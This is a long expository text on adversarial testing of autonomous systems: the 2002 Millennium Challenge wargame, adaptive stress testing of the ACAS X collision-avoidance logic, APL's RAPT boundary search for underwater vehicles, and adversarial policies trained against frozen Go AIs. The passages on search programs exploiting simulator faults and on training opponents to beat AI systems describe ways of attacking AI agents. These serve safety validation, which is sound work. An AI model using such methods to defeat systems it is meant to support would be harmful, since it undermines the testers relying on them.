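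A second fault may have led to the loss of more ships. The model of the ships' self-defence systems was designed for war on the open sea, and in the crowded Gulf it fired on commercial ships and aircraft, so staff switched it off. Kernan thought this might explain the losses to cruise missiles, though he had not yet examined the evidence. Neither setting was realistic, because a real crew would have kept its defences on and tried to tell airliners from missiles. Patriot's record in Iraq the next year showed that such attempts can fail badly. A better model would probably have let Blue shoot down more missiles, at some risk to civilian traffic.

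After the battle, the controllers found that another fault had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The retired Navy officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile and reassessed the damage. Only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, was removed from the list of losses. His correction favoured Blue because it counted every air-launched missile as a miss without using up any of the interceptors Blue needed against the others. The fault therefore explains very little of the defeat. A similar recount for the ships' positions and their disabled defences would have been more informative.

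Later critics also say that Red's motorcycle couriers delivered orders instantly and that its small boats launched missiles longer than the boats themselves. Neither Kernan nor his colleague Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, mentioned these faults in their long briefing. The missile claim would also matter less if, as Van Riper wrote, the small boats achieved little.

Some errors favoured Blue. According to Van Riper, Blue's ships fired 67 more interceptors against ballistic missiles than the Navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch of 50 arrived a year early. The simulation also made Red's SA-20 air defences too easy to destroy. He warned against drawing any conclusion from the apparent success of Blue's missile defence.

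None of these faults explains why the attack surprised Blue's staff. Blue's intelligence summary of 15 July had described Red training to hit a major American ship with many missiles almost simultaneously. Cash, who could see both sides' plans, watched Red prepare while Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea", although Blue's commander sensed what was coming. Cash acknowledged that operational net assessment, which the command had promoted as a way to see and know everything, had failed. The number of ships sunk is unreliable, but the exercise exposed this weakness in one of the concepts it was meant to test.

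Bell said that Van Riper had "sunk my damn navy". The experience made him a strong supporter of red teams, and he estimates that he set up at least 20 of them in later commands.

### A weakened opponent and an exploitable simulator

In the earlier notation, each limit on Red removed scenarios from Ω, the set of feasible scenarios. The worst case among the remaining scenarios can never be worse than the worst case in the full set, so a sponsor who restricts the adversary can make the side under test look safer, but never more vulnerable. This is true even when the sponsor has an honest reason for the limit, such as the 36 hours of C-17 time.

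Some restrictions are unavoidable, but the people who use the results need to know about them. Van Riper's list, with its dates, reasons and estimated effects, is a good model for any adversarial test. Such a list is even more useful when the adversary is a search program, because Van Riper could protest and resign, while a program that searches a restricted Ω returns a milder worst case with no sign that anything is missing.

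Simulator faults can push the result the other way, because an opponent can win by exploiting them instead of any real weakness. Suppose Red has ten plans of attack, each of which would work 30% of the time in reality, but a fault makes one of them appear to work 90% of the time. A test that tries each plan the same number of times would give an average success rate of 36%, which is close to the truth. An opponent who looks for the best plan would choose the one helped by the fault and appear to succeed 90% of the time. The harder an opponent searches, the more likely it is to rely on such a fault.

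An opponent can benefit from a fault in the simulation without cheating or knowing that the fault exists. Van Riper's computers filtered out the true positions of Blue's forces, and he had no access to the controllers' data, but he would still have benefited from the disabled defences. The schedule was another weakness of the exercise rather than of Blue. Kernan complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", and a real enemy could not have counted on a landing within one 36-hour window.

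Much of the later work on the F-35's virtual range went into distinguishing the simulator's faults from those of the system under test. The 2002 recount of air-launched missiles showed one simple way to begin, which is to remove the suspected advantage and see whether the attack still succeeds. The battle itself was hard to replay because live troops were involved. Kernan told reporters that he would prefer to run much of this work in simulation alone, where staff can stop, change the conditions and "redo it time and again".

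## Searching for the likeliest failure in aircraft collision avoidance

A search program can reach a failure through any events its simulator allows, however unlikely. Almost any aircraft will collide with another that swerves into it at the last moment, and such collisions show engineers little that they can fix. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore searches for the most likely failure. Researchers from NASA, Stanford and other American institutions developed it to test ACAS X, a civil system that issues instructions to help aircraft avoid each other.

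### Too rare for random trials

Large airliners must carry a collision avoidance system in case air traffic control and the pilots' lookout both fail. The older system, TCAS, projects the paths of two aircraft forward in straight lines and tells the pilots to climb or descend if they will pass too close. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that TCAS gave more and more unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and that its interconnected rules were hard to change safely.

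ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers. During design, a computer works backwards from the moment of collision to calculate the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the situation and picks the instruction with the lowest expected penalty. The airliner version only advises pilots, who carry out the instruction, but there are also versions for uncrewed aircraft.

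The usual measure of safety is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Testers estimate how often this happens by drawing random encounters from a statistical model of air traffic. American researchers built one such model from nine months of radar tracks, and it preserves patterns such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster.

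Katz and colleagues point out that if the probability of a near collision is one in a billion, testers have to simulate billions of encounters to estimate that probability reliably. A computer that simulated 100 encounters a second would need almost a year to simulate 3 billion, and would have to start again after every change to the logic. The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between tests and changes.

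Testers can save time with importance sampling, which draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur in reality and then corrects the estimated failure rate for the excess. However, it is hard to know in advance which encounters to favour. Importance sampling also treats each encounter as a single draw, whereas a search can try several ways of continuing an encounter that is going badly after ten seconds.

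### A path of small disturbances

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that contains the system under test and its environment. The simulator's state at step *t*, written *s*ₜ, covers positions, speeds, headings and the system's internal memory. At each step the searcher chooses a disturbance *x*ₜ, which is any chance influence on the environment, such as a gust, a sensor error or another pilot's turn. The system then responds, and the simulator moves to the next state.

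Testers supply two more things. A probability model, *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), gives the likelihood of each disturbance in the current state. A set *E* contains all the states that count as failures, which for ACAS X are the near mid-air collisions. A scenario is now a path of disturbances, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The search tries to solve this problem:

maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) · *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) · … · *p*(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ ∈ *E*

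Unlike a pure worst-case search, AST ranks failures by these probabilities. Testers do not have to exclude impossible weather by hand, because a sound weather model assigns it a probability close to zero.

The searcher learns from a reward, which takes one of three forms:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The encounter continues | log *p*(*x*ₜ \| *s*ₜ) |
| It ends in a failure | *R*, a constant of zero or more |
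| It ends without a failure | −*d*, where *d* is the miss distance |

A learning program adds up rewards, but the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The reward for each step is therefore the log of its probability, since the log of a product is the sum of the logs. Among the paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is then the most probable. Before the search has found any failure, the miss distance guides it, because a run in which the aircraft pass 600 feet apart scores better than one in which they pass 3,000 feet apart.

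Suppose an encounter has three steps. The pilot of our aircraft chooses a heading, then an altitude, and then the other aircraft moves. Paths A and B end in a near collision, while in path C the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet.

| Path | Our heading | Our altitude | Other aircraft | Probability | Sum of natural logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Turns (0.2) | Descends (0.3) | Climbs gently (0.1) | 0.006 | −5.1 |
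| B | Straight (0.9) | Level (0.9) | Climbs violently (0.0001) | 0.000081 | −9.4 |
| C | Straight (0.9) | Level (0.9) | Level (0.9) | 0.729 | −0.3 |

With *R* set to zero, A scores −5.1 and B scores −9.4, so the search ranks A higher, as it is 74 times as likely as B. Two of B's three steps are ordinary, but its one violent climb is improbable enough to put its score below A's.

Path C scores about −800 if the programmer measures the miss in feet. In nautical miles the same miss is 0.13, so C's total becomes −0.4 and the search returns C, a harmless flight, instead of either near collision. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) guards against this by adding a large fixed penalty to every run that ends without a failure.

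### Searching without seeing inside

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave Lee and colleagues ACAS X as a compiled program, so they could not read its internal memory. Instead, they let the searcher control the simulator's random number generator. A seed, the number that starts the generator, determines all the chance events in one step of the simulation. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the flight exactly, so the searcher can return to any earlier moment without access to the state.

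The searcher then builds a tree. The root is the start of the encounter, each branch is a seed, and a route from the root outwards is a flight. At every fork, the program picks the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the average total reward of earlier flights from that branch onwards, *N* is the number of visits to the fork and *n* the number of times the program has taken the branch. The second term favours neglected branches, and the constant *c* sets how strongly. From time to time the program also adds a new seed. When it reaches a point it has not visited before, it completes the flight with random seeds, and the result updates the averages along the route. Over many flights, the program spends more of its time on beginnings that have led to close passes.

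Tree search starts over for every encounter. Reinforcement learning can instead train a neural network to choose disturbances based on what it observes. Training takes longer, but the network can then be used on many different encounters.

### What the searches found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while it was still in development. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

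In the first experiment, they drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from the radar-based traffic model and ran a separate search on each. Each search simulated its encounter 2,000 times, with each run lasting at most 50 one-second steps. The search controlled the simulated pilots' actions whenever they had no instruction from ACAS X. The pilots followed instructions perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones.

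The searches found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. Random simulation, given the same computing time on the same laptop, found none. The 18 in 100 figure is not a failure rate, because an adversary had 2,000 attempts to cause a near collision in each encounter.

Several near collisions depended on timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In other cases, an aircraft turned or descended unusually fast, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction during the reaction delay, or a level aircraft suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Most near collisions had several contributing causes.

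A second experiment placed three aircraft on a circle, all heading for the centre, and found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Some exposed a flaw in how ACAS X coordinates aircraft. The system decides pair by pair which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three received contradictory messages. It then gave all three the same climb rate, so they closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this flaw and were working on it, but the search found it without using any information about the software's internals.

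The comparison with TCAS ran two simulators in parallel, one for each system, using the same seeds. The searcher gained reward when the system under test failed and lost reward when the other system failed, which directed it to encounters that only the other system could handle.

| System that failed | Encounters searched | Failing paths | Encounters they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, where TCAS succeeded | 2,700 | 28 | 10 |
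| TCAS, where ACAS X succeeded | 2,700 | 39 | 22 |

The last column is the better guide because the team kept the ten best paths from each encounter, and those paths can be nearly identical. The numbers are small, but they agree with conventional simulations of up to 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS.

The individual cases were more useful to the designers than the totals. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before it alerts, which reduces unnecessary alarms but can leave too little time when aircraft climb or descend very fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions while the pilots were still reacting to the previous ones, and in one encounter the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before nearly colliding. Designers could make ACAS X alert earlier, but this would cause more unnecessary alarms in ordinary traffic, so they had to know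 how likely the dangerous encounters were.

The evidence for ACAS X came from flight tests as well as simulation. Katz and colleagues report that developers flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, partly to validate the simulators. A nine-month trial on flights across the United States then showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed adjustment.

### Where the probabilities can mislead

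The ranking of failures depends on the accuracy of the probability model. Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than their model implied, because ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it issues an instruction, and the simulator left out the effect of those warnings. The simulator also gave the aircraft perfect sensors, so the search could not find failures that began with a sensor error, although the method can include such errors.

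More seriously, the simulator assumes that pilots always obey TCAS. It therefore cannot reproduce an accident like the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, which happened after the pilots of one aircraft followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The Army had made a similar untested assumption about Patriot's crews.

The search also leaves out the probability of the starting position, since it multiplies only the probabilities of what happens afterwards. In one ACAS X failure, the aircraft began in such an unusual arrangement that Lee and colleagues could not tell whether real flights would ever reach it.

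Koren and colleagues argue that the probability of the most likely failure is a useful upper bound, because no other failure is more likely. But the search can settle on a path that is more likely than similar paths but not the most likely overall, and then the bound is wrong. Even a correct bound applies only to individual paths, and their total probability can be much higher. If the most likely failure has a probability of 0.006 and another 100 have a probability of 0.001 each, the total is 0.106, almost 18 times the probability of the most likely path.

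Some newer work therefore looks for the whole range of failures. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, the kind of AI used to generate images, to produce varied sequences of sensor errors that would make a self-driving car crash at a junction. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) addresses failures that need both an unusual environment and unusual behaviour. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, a method that samples first one and then the other succeeds once in a million tries. *DiffTilt* learns the two together and shifts its sampling towards the dangerous combinations.

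*AutoODD* (2025) searches for combinations of weather, cloud and background in which AirTrack fails. AirTrack is a camera-based system for spotting other aircraft.

### Two ships and an outdated adversary

In a November 2026 study, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues applied an updated version of the method to ship collisions. They trained a neural network to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had an automatic collision avoidance system. The network could give each of these two ships up to five new waypoints, with turns of at most 30 degrees, and both ships always had to keep advancing towards their destinations. After more than five days of training on 64 processor cores, the network caused collisions in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it had trained on.

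The researchers then changed the avoidance system so that it turned to port instead of starboard. Collisions caused by the same adversary fell to 19, mostly because it had learned to exploit a starboard turn, rather than because the new version was safer. After further training against both versions, the adversary caused collisions in 55 of 100 situations with either one. A developer who tests each software update against an adversary trained only on earlier versions will therefore tend to overestimate the update's safety.

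The choice of learning algorithm also affected what the search found. Over five training runs, the best of three algorithms averaged 67 collisions and the worst 52. But in one situation, where the target ship was faster than its pursuers, only the worst algorithm found a collision, because it was the only one to try a sharp enough turn. In two other situations, none of the three found a collision, which the researchers attribute to the pursuers being too slow or too badly placed to intercept.

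Likelihood means something weaker here than it did for ACAS X. Sitorus and colleagues penalised abrupt changes of course according to a bell curve they chose themselves, rather than deriving likelihood from shipping records. They also rewarded the adversaries for steering towards an interception. The resulting paths are smooth, but two ships that both try to intercept a third behave more like an enemy than like ordinary traffic.

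### When the other aircraft is hostile

Lee and colleagues could set aside the sudden lunge towards a passing aircraft because airline pilots do not fly like that. A hostile drone might do so on purpose, which would reverse the ranking in the three-step example. If an enemy controls the other aircraft, the last step no longer depends on chance, so path A has a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 and path B has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The violent climb in path B, which the civil search ranked last, is now more than 13 times as likely to succeed as path A, because it works against an aircraft that is flying straight and level.

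Records of past enemy behaviour don't solve this problem, because they come from encounters with earlier systems. A search that penalises unusual enemy moves would direct testers away from surprise attacks such as Van Riper's in 2002.

Testers could instead apply the probability term only to events that no enemy controls, such as weather, equipment faults, and friendly or civilian traffic. Physically possible enemy moves would carry no penalty, or could be penalized for the fuel or missiles they used. The search would then look for the attack that needs the least luck. Testers would again have to decide which enemy moves are feasible, but the search would still penalize failures that depend on freak weather or absurd coincidences. Testers could also drop likelihood altogether and train an opponent to win.

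AST could find some military failures, such as Patriot's in 2003, without this change. Planners could have used schedules and radar records to estimate the probabilities of friendly flights, and AST would then have ranked an ordinary landing among the most likely paths to failure.

### From emergency braking to jammed drones

Developers of automated cars also built search tools, many of which look for any failure rather than the most likely one. *A Tutorial on Sim-ATAV* (Tuncali, 2019) describes a program that places cars, pedestrians, fog and bumps on a virtual road and runs the control software of the car being tested. A second program keeps choosing new arrangements until that car fails.

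In *Software-Defined Defence* (August 2026), Sofia, Mendez and colleagues at fortiss, an institute in Munich, proposed adapting such tools for defence. Their example is OpenSBT, an open-source program that they and the car-parts maker DENSO tried out on automatic emergency braking in two simulators. They argue that its search method is not specific to driving, so engineers could connect it to a drone's navigation or target-recognition software and look for failures under jamming, which drowns out signals, or spoofing, which imitates them.

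To test a drone against jamming or spoofing, the search would control the interference as its disturbance. The score would measure the effect instead of collision distance, for example how far the drone's estimated position is from its true position. The white paper loosely describes the jamming or spoofing itself as the new goal of the search.

The argument is convincing for the algorithm itself. This kind of search needs only a way to set the inputs and a score to improve, and researchers have already applied AST to cars and ships as well as aircraft. Katz and colleagues extend it to flight management software and large language models.

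The simulator is much harder to transfer. Engineers can measure the roads, tyres and sensors needed to model a braking car, but a model of jamming also needs the properties of enemy equipment, some of which are secret. Sofia and colleagues acknowledge that tests of OpenSBT so far cover faults and unusual situations, and that jamming, spoofing and the loss of sensors are "next steps". They propose defence use but have no results from a drone.

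One remedy they suggest for the sim-to-real gap in testing cars is to run the same test in several simulators, since a failure that appears in all of them is less likely to come from a fault in one. But simulators that share a wrong assumption about an enemy's jammer will give the same wrong result, so engineers would have to repeat some of the failures with a real receiver under controlled interference.

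## Mapping where an underwater vehicle's behaviour changes

A simulator can produce far more failures than engineers can repeat with real equipment, so someone has to choose which few to test live. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to help naval test ranges make that choice for underwater vehicles. RAPT searches for performance boundaries, which are places in the scenario space where a small change in the situation causes a large change in the outcome. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it needs no model of how likely each event is.

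### Why test near a boundary

Experts used to write short test scenarios by hand, each aimed at one behaviour, such as avoiding an obstacle. In *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins (2018) argues that these scenarios miss what happens when a vehicle's goals conflict. For instance, a vehicle on a covert survey must surface to fix its position by satellite, but surfacing may reveal its presence. Experts also avoided hard scenarios because they could lose the vehicle if it failed.

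Mullins, who led the work on RAPT's algorithms, argues that a trial teaches little where the vehicle almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Information theory supports this. If testers believe that a vehicle will fail with probability *p*, they can expect a pass-or-fail trial to give them

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.08 when *p* is 0.01, so one trial with an open outcome is worth about twelve with a near-certain one. The comparison assumes that the doubt is in the testers' minds. If the vehicle itself behaves randomly in that scenario, a single result says little about it.

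Testers also need few trials to locate a boundary precisely once they know roughly where it is. Suppose a vehicle gets through a wide gap but collides in a narrow one. If testers always try the width halfway between the last success and the last failure, they can find the critical width to within 1% of the range in seven trials. Evenly spaced trials would take about a hundred. A real mission has many variables and an unknown number of boundaries, so testers must also search where nobody has yet seen one.

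The result is a map of where the failure probability *f(s)* switches between low and high. The map does not give the average failure rate or the worst case, and it would show no boundaries for a vehicle that failed everywhere. However, pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes are very useful for diagnosis, because few differences between them could explain the change.

### Three obstacles and two scores

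Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, demonstrate the method on a simple mission. A simulated vehicle crosses a 2 km area to a goal and then travels to a separate recovery point before its battery runs out. Three square obstacles, each 400 metres wide, stand in the area. Testers can move each one east or north, so six numbers describe a scenario:

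*X* = [*E*₁, *N*₁, *E*₂, *N*₂, *E*₃, *N*₃]

Each run receives two scores, one for the mission and one for safety. Together they define four performance modes:

| Reaches the goal | Reaches the recovery point | Performance mode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total success |
| Yes | No | Mission success only |
| No | Yes | Safety success only |
| No | No | Total failure |

The vehicle's sonar detects obstacles up to 1,000 metres ahead. Its software keeps estimating the distance left to travel and heads for the recovery point as soon as that distance exceeds what the battery allows. The engineers gave it naive decision-making so that there would be boundaries to find.

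*Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) shows that a small shift in an obstacle's position can change how a vehicle fails. In one mission, the vehicle collides when an obstacle's horizontal coordinate is 0.80. At 0.79 it has enough room to avoid the collision, but it gives up on the waypoint because it estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel. If the scale spanned a 2 km area, the difference between the two positions would be 20 metres. Both runs fail the mission, so a tester who recorded only whether the mission succeeded would miss the change in behaviour.

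Trying ten values for each of six variables would take a million runs, and 18 variables would take 10¹⁸. A simulated mission can last hours, and some vehicle software runs only in real time. Mullins therefore also trained a neural network to imitate the vehicle's software at higher speed. The network tended to be less accurate near boundaries, so testers would want to rerun those cases with the original software.

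### How the search picks its next runs

The process has six steps:

1. The tester lists everything that may vary, gives each variable a range, and defines the scores.
2. RAPT runs a first batch of random scenarios, with the vehicle's own decision software in the simulator.
3. It fits a model that predicts the scores of scenarios it has not yet run.
4. It draws a large set of random candidates, rates each by an information measure, and runs the best ones.
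5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has spent its allotted runs.
6. It groups the results and locates the boundaries between the groups.

The original model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a score from nearby results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Its information measure is

*M*(*X*) = |∇*μ*(*X*)|ᵍ · *σ*(*X*)ᵛ

where *μ*(*X*) is the predicted score of scenario *X* and |∇*μ*(*X*)| is the steepness with which that prediction changes around *X*. A steep slope suggests a boundary. The uncertainty *σ*(*X*) grows with the distance from completed runs, and this draws the search towards unexplored areas. The tester sets the exponents *g* and *v* to give more weight to slope or to uncertainty.

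Three invented candidates show how the measure works:

| Candidate scenario | Slope | Uncertainty | *M* with *g* = 1, *v* = 1 | *M* with *g* = 2, *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a boundary that many runs have covered | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.041 |
| In a flat area without any runs | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| On a slope with few runs nearby | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.180 |

The measure multiplies its two factors, so a candidate scores well only if both are high. Adding them would have given 0.95, 0.95 and 1.1, which barely separates the candidates.

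Gaussian processes become slow with large data sets, since ten times as many runs take about a thousand times as long to process. A second version of the search therefore uses only the completed runs nearest each candidate. It replaces the slope with the variance of those runs' scores, and the uncertainty with their average distance from the candidate. If the scores are categories, it replaces the variance with the share of pairs whose scores differ. Among ten neighbours, five successes and five failures give 25 differing pairs out of 45, or 0.56, while nine successes and one failure give 9 out of 45, or 0.2.

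Once the runs are complete, RAPT sorts them by performance mode. A clustering algorithm then separates each mode into connected regions, whose number and shape don't have to be specified in advance. For each run, the program finds the nearest run with a different outcome. If the two are close enough, they form a boundary pair. The tester receives a list of these pairs ranked by distance.

### How much the search saves

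The 2017 paper compares the Gaussian process search with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into equal slices and takes one sample from every slice. On mathematical surfaces with known boundaries, the search covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many samples. Mullins later compared both versions with a Sobol sequence, which spreads its points evenly through the space:

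| Test surface and measure | Sobol | Gaussian process | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables: samples needed to cover 90% of the boundaries | 1,100 | 600 | 500 |
| Three variables: samples needed to cover 90% of the boundaries | 26,200 | 21,300 | 12,100 |
| Three variables: share of 3,000 samples that fell near a boundary | 3.5% | 7.4% | 12.2% |

The nearest-neighbour search needed slightly less than half as many samples as Sobol on both surfaces. But adding the third variable multiplied the number of samples it needed by 24, so a better search only delays the rapid growth in the number of runs.

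The nearest-neighbour search lost about 90% of its precision and did no better than Sobol when Mullins added up to ten variables that had no effect on the outcome. A revised version, which estimates each variable's influence and shrinks the weak ones, lost only about 15%.

Mullins then tried this revised version on a mission with 18 variables, which engineers at the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Keyport, Washington, helped design. The vehicle had to survey three areas in a set order, surface in a given zone during a time window to transmit data, and avoid obstacles and a no-go area, all in a changing tide. Each method had a million runs, at least 850,000 of them valid. The search gave the rarer boundaries at least 50% more samples than Sobol did, but its samples were on average only about 10% closer to a boundary.

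The size of the space helps to explain why that gain is modest. A million runs over 18 variables amount to a grid with only about two values per variable. Mullins calculates that a distance of only 0.01 on the normalised scale can correspond to moving a small obstacle by 457 metres or starting the mission 27 minutes later. Two scenarios in a pair may therefore differ more than the normalised distance between them suggests.

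Some pairs were still informative. In one, the vehicle could not find a way past a barrier, eventually left to transmit its data, and failed the mission. A shorter transmission window made it leave earlier, which saved enough fuel to complete the mission, although it crossed the no-go area on the way home. An expert writing scenarios by hand would be unlikely to guess that a shorter window could help the vehicle complete its mission.

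### When one scenario has several outcomes

The early simulations were deterministic, so a scenario always ended the same way. In a study reported in 2019, Mullins and colleagues added random currents and drift in the inertial navigation system, which estimates the vehicle's position from its own motion. They generated 40,000 scenarios by varying the start time and the positions of an obstacle and a no-go area, and ran each one ten times. Small navigation errors sometimes carried the vehicle through the no-go area or past a survey area, even though it was following the same general route. The sharp boundary between outcomes therefore became a band of scenarios that could end either way.

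To measure how such blur affects the search, they built artificial surfaces with the same property and widened the band step by step. The adaptive search outperformed Sobol until the band's standard deviation reached 0.35. By then the bands around different boundaries overlapped and the search had no pattern left to follow, so it spread its samples evenly, as Sobol does. The study did not establish an equivalent limit for a vehicle at sea.

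Errors that can occur anywhere are harder to handle than errors near a boundary, because each stray result resembles a boundary. Mullins found that the search's performance dropped steeply as the rate of such errors rose from zero to 10%, though it remained better than Sobol's.

One of the 40,000 scenarios exposed a weakness in the scores. In about half of its runs the vehicle returned home safely, and in the others it hit an obstacle on the way back. The tide was near its peak, and a small error in the estimated position determined whether the vehicle calculated that it had enough fuel to continue. The engineers wanted to find this kind of change in decision-making, but the pass-or-fail mission score varied less here than in other scenarios, where the vehicle made the same decision every time and narrowly hit or missed its target.

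The engineers responded by also clustering the results on continuous measures, such as the closest distance to a waypoint. A new algorithm could process 66 of these measures in about 20 seconds, while the old one took two hours. The boundaries it found stayed in place as navigation drift increased, but those based on pass-or-fail scores blurred until they separated successes from failures no better than chance.

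### A difficult setting without an enemy

RAPT is adversarial only in a limited sense. It can place a barrier across the vehicle's route, shorten the transmission window or start the mission at peak tide. Unlike adaptive stress testing, however, it fixes these conditions before the run begins, so nothing in the published missions reacts to what the vehicle does. RAPT also doesn't search specifically for failures, because its information measure gives a narrow success the same value as a narrow failure.

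The 2017 design lists an adversary among the things a tester can describe, so a tester could add a scripted patrol boat and vary its speed or starting position. The search would find the speeds at which the vehicle's behaviour changes, but the boat would use only the tactics in its script.

A map of boundaries could still help against a thinking enemy. If the variables include the position of a net or barge that an enemy could move, the distance to the nearest boundary shows how small a change would make the vehicle fail.

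### Five pairs of tests at Keyport

In November 2017 the APL team tested RAPT's predictions in the water at Keyport, using an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped vehicle about 1.5 metres long. They had already measured its drag, buoyancy and battery use in Chesapeake Bay to improve the simulator. They could make only 24 runs at the range, so they chose five boundary pairs from about 123,000 completed simulations of a smaller mission with 13 variables.

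Two scenarios that lie just on either side of a boundary are informative in simulation but risky to use in a live test, because a slight error in the simulator could mean that both actually fall on the same side. The team therefore simulated 2,000 slightly altered versions of each chosen scenario. Most of the scenarios were much closer to a boundary than the original data had suggested, and several were next to boundaries the team had not noticed. For the two most sensitive pairs, the engineers prepared versions with the scenarios further apart.

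The precaution was useful because the tidal data they had received was almost unrelated to the real currents. The vehicle's speed also differed from the simulated speed, but the dissertation describes it as faster in one passage and slower in another.

| Change in behaviour that the pair tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a no-go area close to a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
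| Abandoning a waypoint near a no-go area | Appeared as predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
| Leaving the survey early to transmit | Appeared after engineers altered the transmission windows |
| Resuming the survey after transmitting | Appeared after engineers reduced the battery level, but the vehicle turned back earlier than predicted |
| Transmitting before the survey | Matched the simulation in the only run of each scenario before bad weather |

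Mullins counts all five boundaries as confirmed. On a stricter count, two pairs matched outright, a third showed the intended change on a different route, and two needed adjustment. Those two are still useful because the simulations had already shown that they were fragile. But the adjustments show that RAPT was more reliable at predicting which decisions would change than the exact conditions for the change. Mullins suggests measuring this kind of shift during the first live runs and using it to correct the predictions for later ones.

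The trial also did not test perception. The range had no suitable way to put large obstacles in the water, and the Iver2 had no sonar to detect them, so the vehicle steered around imaginary no-go areas that its software detected with a simulated sonar. The tests checked the vehicle's decisions and movements in real water, but they could not reveal failures caused by poor sonar images.

### Use and successors

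APL installed RAPT at Keyport, where Mullins expected it to help design further tests of underwater vehicles. The trade publication UST Media later listed it among tools already in use, and the DoD's 2025 guidebook includes adversarial testing among its methods for autonomous systems. There is stronger evidence that adversarial testing has been adopted than there is of its results. The published demonstrations used APL's own vehicle software, some of it with deliberate weaknesses, so it is unclear from them how many faults RAPT would find in a vehicle whose makers had already removed the obvious ones.

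Paul Stankiewicz, a member of the RAPT team, applied the approach to surface vessels. *Path Planning and Performance Evaluation Strategies for Marine Robotic Systems* (Stankiewicz, 2022) combined adaptive scenario generation with clustering to test software that steers a vessel under the international collision rules. The method found several kinds of unexpected failure. Stankiewicz also ran selected scenarios on the water with a 29-foot autonomous boat, including encounters in which the boat had conflicting obligations under the rules.

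The same dissertation also compares software versions by modelling each version's results across the scenario space, then searching for clusters of scenarios in which the new version does worse. This can expose an update that makes behaviour worse in one region even though it raises the average score.

Johns Hopkins APL has since developed the Performance Analysis Toolset, which scores how well uncrewed surface vessels follow the collision rules. Experts previously graded manoeuvres by hand from the bridge, and they disagreed over details such as whether a proper turn should be 25 or 30 degrees. Navy programmes including Sea Hunter and Sea Hawk have used the toolset. In an early comparison, its scores showed some correlation with those of ship-handling instructors, but APL considered it too soon to draw conclusions. The toolset grades encounters but does not search for difficult ones, and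 APL's announcement does not mention RAPT. A search like RAPT's could use such scores, but any error in them would shift the boundaries it finds.

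## Training an opponent, from Go programs to simulated ground combat

RAPT fixes each scenario before the vehicle moves, so an enemy boat in it could only follow a script. A trained opponent reacts to the system under test and learns over many games which reactions make that system lose. The strategy it learns is called an adversarial policy. The best-documented examples come from the board game Go, where such opponents beat programs far stronger than any human. A US Army research centre now has a project to train opponents for simulated ground combat.

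### Training against a frozen system

Testers first freeze the system, so that it keeps playing but stops learning. Let *v* be the frozen system, *a* the opponent's policy and *W(a, v)* the probability that the opponent wins. Training searches for the policy that makes this probability as high as possible:

*a*\* = argmax *W(a, v)*, over all policies *a*

Game theorists call *a*\* the best response to *v*. Finding it is like searching for the worst scenario in Ω, except that a policy contains a reply to every situation that can arise, so it can set a trap many moves in advance.

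Strong Go programs normally learn by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from both sides' moves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) instead uses "victim-play", in which an opponent plays against a frozen program that is no longer learning. The opponent learns only from its own turns because it is trained to beat the program, not to imitate it. Before each move, it searches a tree of possible continuations, favouring the most promising moves on its own turns and using the frozen program's neural network to choose moves on the other side's turns.

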